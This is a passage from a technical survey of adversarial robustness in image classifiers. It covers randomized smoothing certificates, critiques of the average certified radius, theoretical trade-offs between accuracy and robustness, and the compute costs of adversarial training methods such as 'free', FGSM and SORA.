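The protected region is now stretched, allowing larger changes to pixels with stronger noise. For two pixels with σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 2 and R = 1, the guarantee covers a change of almost 2 to the second pixel alone, but less than 0.5 to the first alone. The largest circle inside this region has a radius of 0.5, because the weakest noise sets the ordinary ℓ2 radius. Hong and colleagues report improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii. Users gain less if attackers can concentrate on the weakly protected pixels.

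### Average certified radius

Researchers often sum up a smoothed classifier in one number, the average certified radius (ACR). They average the radii over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that the field should stop using ACR.

A useless classifier can provably have an average certified radius (ACR) as high as one likes. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half of the test set. All its votes agree, so those images get the largest radius that the number of noisy copies allows, and this radius grows without limit as more copies are used. With σ = 1 and 50 noisy copies per image, its ACR is 0.565, against 0.544 for a classifier that gets 90% of the noisy votes right on every image. The useless classifier is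 slightly behind with 100 copies and always ahead from 200 copies on.

The formula also makes the radius grow far more from progress on easy images than on hard ones. Raising the share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. Sun and colleagues examined the leading training methods and found that all of them had raised ACR while doing worse than plain noise training on hard images. A face recognition system with a high ACR might still never learn to recognize some people's faces.

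They then designed a training method that exploits this weakness by discarding hard images partway through training and concentrating on easy ones. It achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10. These results are for σ = 0.5, and CAT-RS is the best of the earlier methods:

| Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
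| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 27.1% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 29.0% |

The last two columns show that the newer methods made progress at larger radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. But of the ten papers in their survey that introduced a new model and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on ACR alone. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius or, when sample sizes differ, the whole distribution of vote shares.

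### The limits of smoothing in ℓ∞

Gaussian noise naturally gives an ℓ2 guarantee. To turn it into an ℓ∞ guarantee, the developer divides the radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, because changing every value by ε is a change of ε√d in ℓ2. For the radius of 1.16 from the first example:

| Dataset | Values per image | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 5.35/255 |
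| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 0.76/255 |

On small images, randomized smoothing can still compete with interval bounds against ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues' smaller classifier certified 63.8% of images at that radius, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 was at least as high. This is close to the 64.4% of the best interval-trained network in CTBench, and the classifier's clean accuracy was seven points higher. But a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. The best network in Sun and colleagues' comparison certified 23.1% of images at 1.75, while interval-trained networks certified about 35% at 8/255.

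On ImageNet, certifying robustness to the usual ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 would require a certified ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range of pixel values from black to white.

Papers from 2020 examined whether another kind of noise could avoid the division by √d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that the strength of any noise giving an ℓ∞ guarantee for every base classifier must grow like √d on 99% of the pixels, so the noise eventually obscures the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that when the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the dependence on d is essentially no better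 than with Gaussian noise.

Yang, Duan and colleagues proved the most general result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020). For large d, no smoothing scheme that uses only the probabilities of the answers can certify a useful share of inputs beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, even if the noise varies freely from one input to the next. The theorem does not rule out methods that also use information about the network's inner workings. This obstacle does not exist for ℓ1 changes. Yang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 2 from 26% to 42% by switching to uniform noise.

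Higher resolution partly compensates for this. Cohen and colleagues show that a picture with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the noise, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The ℓ2 radius and √d both double, so in this ideal case the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. ImageNet pictures are seven times as wide as those in CIFAR-10, so σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to σ = 3.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks in the table above stop at σ = 1, where clean accuracy is already down to 60% or less. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths images in lower-dimensional spaces to get better ℓ2 certificates. Despite its title, it is unrelated to the method of Sun, Mao and Vechev.

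### Stable answers and correct answers

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate does not show that the answer is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. If an attacker moves a picture of a truck well into the region that the model labels "ship", the altered picture can get its own certificate.

Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, each input gets a certified radius of about 0.34, although the classifier has learnt nothing. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look for adversarial examples. In their view, the only reliable information users get from certification today is that some inputs fail to get a certificate.

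Developers judge a model by its certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers, so a constant classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that this lower bound on accuracy under attack holds for any attack within the given norm and budget. A certified accuracy of 65.5% at a radius of 0.5 means that such attacks can cause wrong answers on at most 34.5% of the test images, apart from the small sampling risk. The same should hold approximately in use if the original inputs resemble the test set.

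A certificate for a single input is also more informative than Cullen and colleagues' example suggests, as long as the attacker stays within the budget. If a possibly altered input has a certified radius larger than the budget, the original lies within that radius and gets the same answer. The user still cannot tell whether someone altered the input, but knows that any alteration did not change the answer. To judge whether the answer is right, the user still has to rely on the model's average accuracy.

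Both replies depend on the budget, and here the criticism is harder to answer. A real attacker can rotate the picture or make changes that are small in ℓ∞ but large in ℓ2. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think a false sense of security is likely to cancel out the benefit. They offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates, so that part of their case remains a prediction.

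## Theory: why robustness costs accuracy and data

Robust networks are usually less accurate on clean images than standard ones, and the best of them needed far more training images and parameters. Some theorists argue that no training method can avoid these drawbacks because they follow from the data itself, while others attribute them to the training methods. The theorems on both sides are about idealised tasks, so their relevance to photographs depends on how well their assumptions fit.

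### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. As in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class with probability p. Each of the d weak features is a random number with variance 1 and mean +η in class +1 and −η in class −1.

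Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean of ±0.02 but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 towards the other class. For an example of class +1, the average of the weak features then centres on −0.02, and its sign is right only 2.3% of the time. The attack can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only that sign is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

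The most accurate classifier for clean data weighs both kinds of feature and is right 99.2% of the time, but the same attack lowers its accuracy to about 10%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer design escapes the conflict. If a classifier's clean error is δ, then against a budget of at least 2η

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

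The factor of 19 comes from examples whose strong feature points to +1 while their weak features look like class −1. In clean data, 5% of class −1 looks like this, and a very accurate classifier has to label most of these examples −1. But the attacker can make 95% of class +1 look exactly the same, and the classifier then labels those −1 too.

More data does not help, because the proof holds even for a classifier chosen with full knowledge of the true distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. Outside one special case, adversarial training lowers the model's clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data.

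Tsipras and colleagues tested their explanation on MNIST with linear classifiers. Standard training gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the class, while adversarial training ignored them. Standard training on only the strongly related pixels produced a robust classifier. Adding weakly related pixels made the classifier more accurate but less robust, as in the artificial task.

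### Are real image classes far enough apart?

The theorem needs a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attacker who can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image sets do not meet these conditions. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class, and these are the smallest distances they found:

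| Dataset | From test to training pictures | Between training pictures | Budget in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The analysis of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, excludes a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The perturbation budget for Restricted ImageNet is only about a third of the usual 4/255, but its classes are far enough apart for 4/255 as well.

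If every pair of classes is separated by more than twice the attacker's budget, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. Suppose the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 between classes held for all possible pictures, and an attacker changed a picture of a ship by 0.031. The result would be at most 0.031 from the nearest ship and at least 0.181 from any picture in another class, so the classifier would still answer "ship".

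Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. They acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images, while they measured only those in the datasets.

A large distance between the pictures in a sample does not rule out a trade-off on new pictures. Suppose we drew 50,000 examples from the artificial task above, with its 10,000 weak features. Any two examples would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because the features are so noisy and numerous. That is 100 times the attacker's budget, so the task would easily pass the separation test, but no classifier for it is both accurate and robust.

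The experiments of Yang and colleagues are better evidence that training methods are partly responsible for the lost accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.5% of training images under PGD attack, but only 43.5% of test images. To narrow such gaps, they added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised a TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged. On SVHN, it raised another TRADES network's accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised only clean accuracy.

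Better methods have raised accuracy both on clean images and under attack, as expected if part of the loss is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network, for example, is more accurate on both measures than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. According to Bunzel, the newest robust models are closer to standard models in accuracy than early ones were, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

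A recent theorem also limits how much accuracy a robust classifier must lose. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the best robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible on clean data. If the model is flexible enough, the distance between the two in the input space is at most of order √ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore cuts the limit to a half in the first case and to a quarter in the second. Because the theorem limits distance, the loss of accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary.

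### Why robust training needs more examples

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centres, θ and −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The learner has to estimate θ from examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A single example gives a poor estimate of each coordinate, because the noise is five times as large as the signal. Yet a linear classifier that uses this example as its weights gets more than 99.9% of new examples right, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel.

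An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can make the errors add up instead, which lowers the classifier's accuracy to about 47%. If the learner sets the weights by averaging four examples, the errors are half as large, and accuracy under the same attack returns to above 99.9%.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, when σ grows like d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, and on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack, whatever its model or computing power. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, so √d is seven times as large, but nobody has shown that real pictures follow the formula.

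Schmidt and colleagues also describe a task in which robustness needs no extra data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer value. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding such a rounding layer sharply reduced the number of digits needed for robust training, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A defence that works on MNIST may therefore depend on a property that photographs lack.

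In experiments on three image datasets, models always needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. One of the datasets, SVHN, has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show where accuracy levels off. Accuracy without an attack stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

Later gains from training on generated images only partly fit this theory. A generator trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures adds no information about the world, so it could not help a learner that already made the best use of those pictures. To the extent that such generators raised robust accuracy, earlier methods were failing to use some of the information in the pictures, which is consistent with the view of Yang and colleagues.

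### Why smooth fitting needs more parameters

A robust network has to fit its training data smoothly, with scores that change little when the input changes a little. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that this takes many more parameters than fitting the data in any other way. For n examples with d features each, about n parameters are normally enough for a perfect fit, but a smooth fit takes about n·d. In between, a model with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant L of at least roughly

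L ≥ √( n·d / p )

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter thus doubles the lowest value that L can have.

The proof counts functions. Suppose the labels are random, with about half of them +1 and half −1:

1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The theorem assumes this property of the data, called isoperimetry.
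2. Any one function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits all n random labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions.
4. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

The theorem applies to real, non-random labels whenever they contain some noise and the model's training error is below the noise level. Its conclusion need not hold if a developer stops training before the network starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke connect this with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping helps adversarial training.

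Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, and call the comparison highly speculative. The 60,000 digits have 784 pixels each, but they vary in far fewer independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is rough, but much closer to these results than the few tens of thousands of parameters expected under the ordinary rule.

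For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million pictures, they estimate that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The usual benchmark with 1,000 classes has about 1.3 million training pictures, which would lower the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. The largest LipNeXt network has 2 billion parameters and certifies 41.2% of ImageNet pictures at a small ℓ2 budget, so it may only just have reached the necessary size. The law gives only a minimum size, and a network above it may still not be robust.

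The law of robustness also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for other kinds of data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later extensions, including one to classification losses and one that assumes almost nothing about the data. The latter gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this version places almost no constraint on image classifiers.

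### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Suppose all ships lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and all trucks between 1 and 2, evenly spread. A classifier that splits them at 1 makes no errors. But if an attacker can move each input by 0.1, no classifier can be robust on more than 90% of inputs, because the attacker can make ships and trucks near the boundary look alike. If the gap between the classes were more than 0.2, a classifier could be robust on every input.

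Zhang and Sun (2024) try to calculate such ceilings for real data in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They estimate how the examples in each class are distributed, blur each distribution over the attacker's budget, and calculate how much of the data then lies too close to another class. The method does well on Moons, an artificial set of two-dimensional points whose distribution is known. Its estimated ceiling is 85.7%, and a network with certified training reached 84.2%.

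For CIFAR-10, they calculate a ceiling of 67.49% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The best certified accuracy in their comparison was 62.84%, from 2023. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already reported slightly more with randomized smoothing, 63% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. That radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255, although the guarantee is probabilistic.

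None of these results exceeds the ceiling, but results under attack make the ceiling hard to believe. It should apply to the true robust accuracy of any classifier, certified or not. Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood AutoAttack on 73.7% of images at 8/255, and it must be at least as robust at 2/255. If the ceiling is right, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for more than 6% of the images, even with four times the perturbation budget.

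The likely weak point is the estimate of the distributions. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every training picture and adds the bumps up. In 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 pictures are far too few to show where a class ends, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The pictures themselves do not overlap. Yang and colleagues measured the closest two from different classes as 0.212 apart, and a gap of 0.016 would be enough to prevent overlap at this budget.

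Zhang and Sun answer the separation argument by arguing that photographs lose information, so some pictures have no certain label. When people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, their labels were not unanimous for more than a third of the images. This is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but careless answers can also cause disagreement. In Bartoldson and colleagues' small study, people would have classified about 90% of the images correctly even at 8/255. A ceiling below 100% is plausible, but 67.49% is probably much too low.

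### Useful but fragile features

These theorems do not explain why standard networks are so fragile. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks rely on real patterns in the data that people cannot see. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. For classes y = ±1, a feature is useful if E[ y·f(x) ] is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the class. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even after an attacker changes every input to lower it. Standard training rewards any useful feature, including fragile ones such as the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues.

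To test this idea, they built a training set whose labels look wrong:

1. Take a picture, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly so that a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on such pictures only, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

With randomly chosen classes, the new network got 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, when guessing would give 10%. It would have learnt nothing useful if adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of one network. The researchers then made the task harder by giving all dogs the same wrong label, and doing likewise for the other classes. Accuracy was still 43.7%, although a network that learnt what people see would now get nearly every test picture wrong.

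They also did the reverse and removed fragile features. They altered an unrelated picture until its inner values in an adversarially trained network matched those of a training picture. Standard training on these pictures gave a network good accuracy with and without an attack, so the fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. The theory also explains why adversarial examples often fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Network designs that learnt more from the mislabelled pictures were also easier to fool with examples made for another network.

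The experiments show that useful fragile features exist, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features. A new network cannot learn to classify from these examples. They also describe data for which a perfect and robust classifier exists, though standard training finds a fragile one, so fragile features do not always force a trade-off. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether these features are real aspects of the world or artefacts, which matters for using them in science.

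### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They consider the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including ones that no camera would produce. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. For a standard network, the result usually still looks like noise.

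They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

( Σ λᵢ )² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural pictures of one class have a ratio of about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, puts their dimension at about 20. That method gives at least 500 for the network.

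ImageNet networks and CLIP showed the same mismatch. A standard ResNet-50's regions had more than 130,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, while natural pictures have about 20. CLIP's regions were as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

If a "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a random ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. This model shows the right tendency but does not fully explain adversarial examples, because changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3.

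Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with very different levels of robustness. The networks with higher accuracy under AutoAttack had regions with fewer dimensions, and random starting points were further from these regions. Nobody had trained the networks to have smaller regions. The same pattern appeared among ImageNet networks.

Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural pictures. In one with 71.1% accuracy under attack, the regions for horse, dog and deer came closer, with ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples were recognisable as those animals. In a network with 43.2% accuracy under attack, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and the samples looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their regions are about as low-dimensional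 as human concepts.

The correlation is clear, but it does not show that large regions cause fragility, because adversarial training could reduce both independently. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the difference. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even about test images they classify correctly, so they reach 90% only on unusually clear images, while a standard network reaches it on most ordinary ones.

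Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone would not explain why the entire region shrinks, but the two accounts may describe the same change. A network that stops relying on invisible patterns will no longer classify noise as a cat with high confidence, so its "cat" region will lose most of the images that were there only because of those patterns. An experiment that reduced the region's dimension directly, without adversarial training, could show whether a smaller region is enough to make a network robust.

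## The costs of each level compared

With current methods, a more robust model has lower clean accuracy and needs more training time, more data and more computation per prediction. The table compares the best results so far on the two most common ℓ∞ benchmarks. In the training column, 1 is the compute needed for one standard update of the parameters. A pass is one run of the network on one image. Cells are empty where the known results are for another norm or budget.

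| Benchmark | Level | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Cost per training update | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Standard training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Altered data (AugMix) | 94.9% | | | about 3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Adversarial training (MeanSparse) | 93.6% | 75.3% | | about 9 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified training (MTL-IBP) | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% | | 1 |
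| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Lipschitz network (BRONet) | | 21.0% | | | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Randomized smoothing | | | | about 1 | 100 to 100,000 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Standard training (ResNet-50) | 76.1% | | | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Altered data (AugMix, ResNet-50) | 77.5% | | | about 3 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Adversarial training (MeanSparse, Swin-L) | 78.8% | 62.1% | | | 1 |

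The standard network's certified accuracy must be zero, because no valid certificate can cover an image on which an attack succeeds. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks have few entries because researchers usually certify them in ℓ2. The best smoothed classifier in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* has 25% certified accuracy when its ℓ2 guarantee is converted to the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. That is about ten points less than certified training achieves at the same clean accuracy.

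The table makes certified training look worse than it is, because the adversarially trained network is far larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. CTBench used the same network and data for both methods. Certified training with MTL-IBP matched the accuracy of PGD adversarial training under attack, but its clean accuracy was 24 points lower.

### Clean accuracy lost, and compared with what

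On ImageNet, robustness seems to cost nothing, since the adversarially trained model is more accurate on clean pictures than the standard one. But the robust model is a Swin-L, a much larger and newer design than the ResNet-50. Bunzel examined this problem for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, comparing each model's clean accuracy with several kinds of standard model. Some references come from the Papers with Code leaderboard, such as its best entry, its median entry and the best entry up to the year in which the robust model appeared. Another is a standard model of the same design. These are the mean losses in percentage points:

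| Benchmark | Robust models | Against the best standard model | Against the best up to that year | Against the median standard model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

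The relevant column depends on the question. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a researcher needs to compare the robust model with a standard model of the same design. A company that could otherwise use the best standard model loses accuracy relative to that model. The leading robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best standard model but only 3.8 points less accurate than the median one. The year makes little difference, because the best standard models on the leaderboard appeared early.

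Of the 184 robust models matched to a standard model, 94 have only an approximate match in design. For WideResNet-70-16, a common choice in robustness research, Bunzel found no published accuracy for standard training and used that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The larger network would probably score higher with standard training, so this match understates the loss of accuracy. It also makes the leading ℓ2 model appear 0.17 points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

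On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches exaggerate the loss. The leading model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match has an accuracy of 95.34%. WideResNet-40-8 has exactly that accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the benchmark seems to have used an accuracy from the wrong dataset. The mean loss of 14.0 points, from the ten models with exact matches, is therefore more believable than 17.5.

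Even models with exactly the same design can differ in how they were trained. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the older of two published sets of weights for each standard design. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.1% in Rusak and colleagues' comparison and 81.2% in Li and colleagues', so the training recipe can change accuracy by about five percentage points.

The means also include old and weak models, one of which was 54.8 points below the best standard model. The ten most robust models do better, trailing the best standard model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. The 5.9-point loss lowers accuracy from 99.5% to 93.6%, which means almost 13 times as many errors on ordinary images.

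### Counting the passes in training

A standard update needs one forward pass, which computes the scores and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD attack step adds another pass of each kind. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that training against k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or 8 times as much for seven steps. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, standard training took 780 minutes and seven-step training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long.

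The rule gives slightly too high a figure because an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, not for the parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues count more finely for their ten-step training with the TRADES loss, using one forward pass as the unit:

1. A standard update costs 3 units, since its backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.
2. Each attack step costs 2 units, or 20 for all ten.
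3. The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which costs 1 unit.
4. The final loss and its gradient cost 6 units, because they involve both the clean and the attacked image.

The total is 27 units, nine times that of a standard update. Training compute also depends on the number of updates. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, 100 times as many as in 100 passes through CIFAR-10. This would take about 900 times as much compute as standard training of the same network for 100 passes.

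Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so a certified training update on the interval loss alone should take about twice as much computation as a standard update. Storing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron should also roughly double the memory for intermediate values. MTL-IBP also needs computation for the attack steps, and tighter linear bounds take more computation than intervals.

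### "Free" and one-step training

Shafahi and colleagues avoid separate attack steps by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image. After each backward pass, they update the parameters and shift the adversarial change by the full budget, clipping it where necessary. They repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry the change over to the next batch. Because they make only 1/m as many passes through the data, the number of updates, and so the amount of computation, stays the same as in standard training.

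| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0% | 780 |
| "Free", m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| "Free", m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the method matched seven-step PGD in a seventh of the time. It also made robust training on ImageNet practical for small groups. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet network in about two days on four GPUs, while two earlier teams had used 53 and 128. But the method is "free" only relative to a standard run of the same length. Wong and colleagues point out that it still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, where standard training can finish in minutes.

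Wong and colleagues' own "fast" method is FGSM with a random start, which needs only one attack step. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared it with about twenty other methods, using one ResNet-18 design, the same training schedule and no extra data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory |
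|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 | 1.4 GB |
| "Free" training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 | 1.4 GB |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 | 1.4 GB |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 | 2.0 GB |
| FGSM starting from earlier changes | 79.7% | 49.9% | 2,647 | 2.5 GB |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 | 1.9 GB |

NuAT, which penalises large changes in the network's output near each image, came within half a point of PGD and took 42% as long. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but the methods surpass only the version of PGD without weight averaging, which scored 44.3%. Some one-step methods also remain unreliable, such as ELLE, which averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. That spread suggests that one of the runs collapsed.

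These times don't include the search for settings that prevent a collapse. At 1,902 seconds each, four trial runs of the "fast" method take longer than one run of PGD. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found that settings chosen for standard benchmarks often fail elsewhere. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, two one-step methods that do well on CIFAR-10 had less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A search for better settings found none that worked well on both datasets.

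Their own method, SORA, adjusts the size of the attack step during training. It compares the gradient before the step, g, with the gradient after it, g′, both of which training computes anyway. With p for the signs of g, the step size is

α = 0.02 / ( 1 − p·g′ / ‖g‖₁ )

up to a maximum of 16/255. If the loss is linear, the two gradients agree, the denominator is zero and the step takes its maximum size. If the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ falls to 0.5, the step shrinks to 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then draws a random step for each pixel value between zero and this size, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed step.

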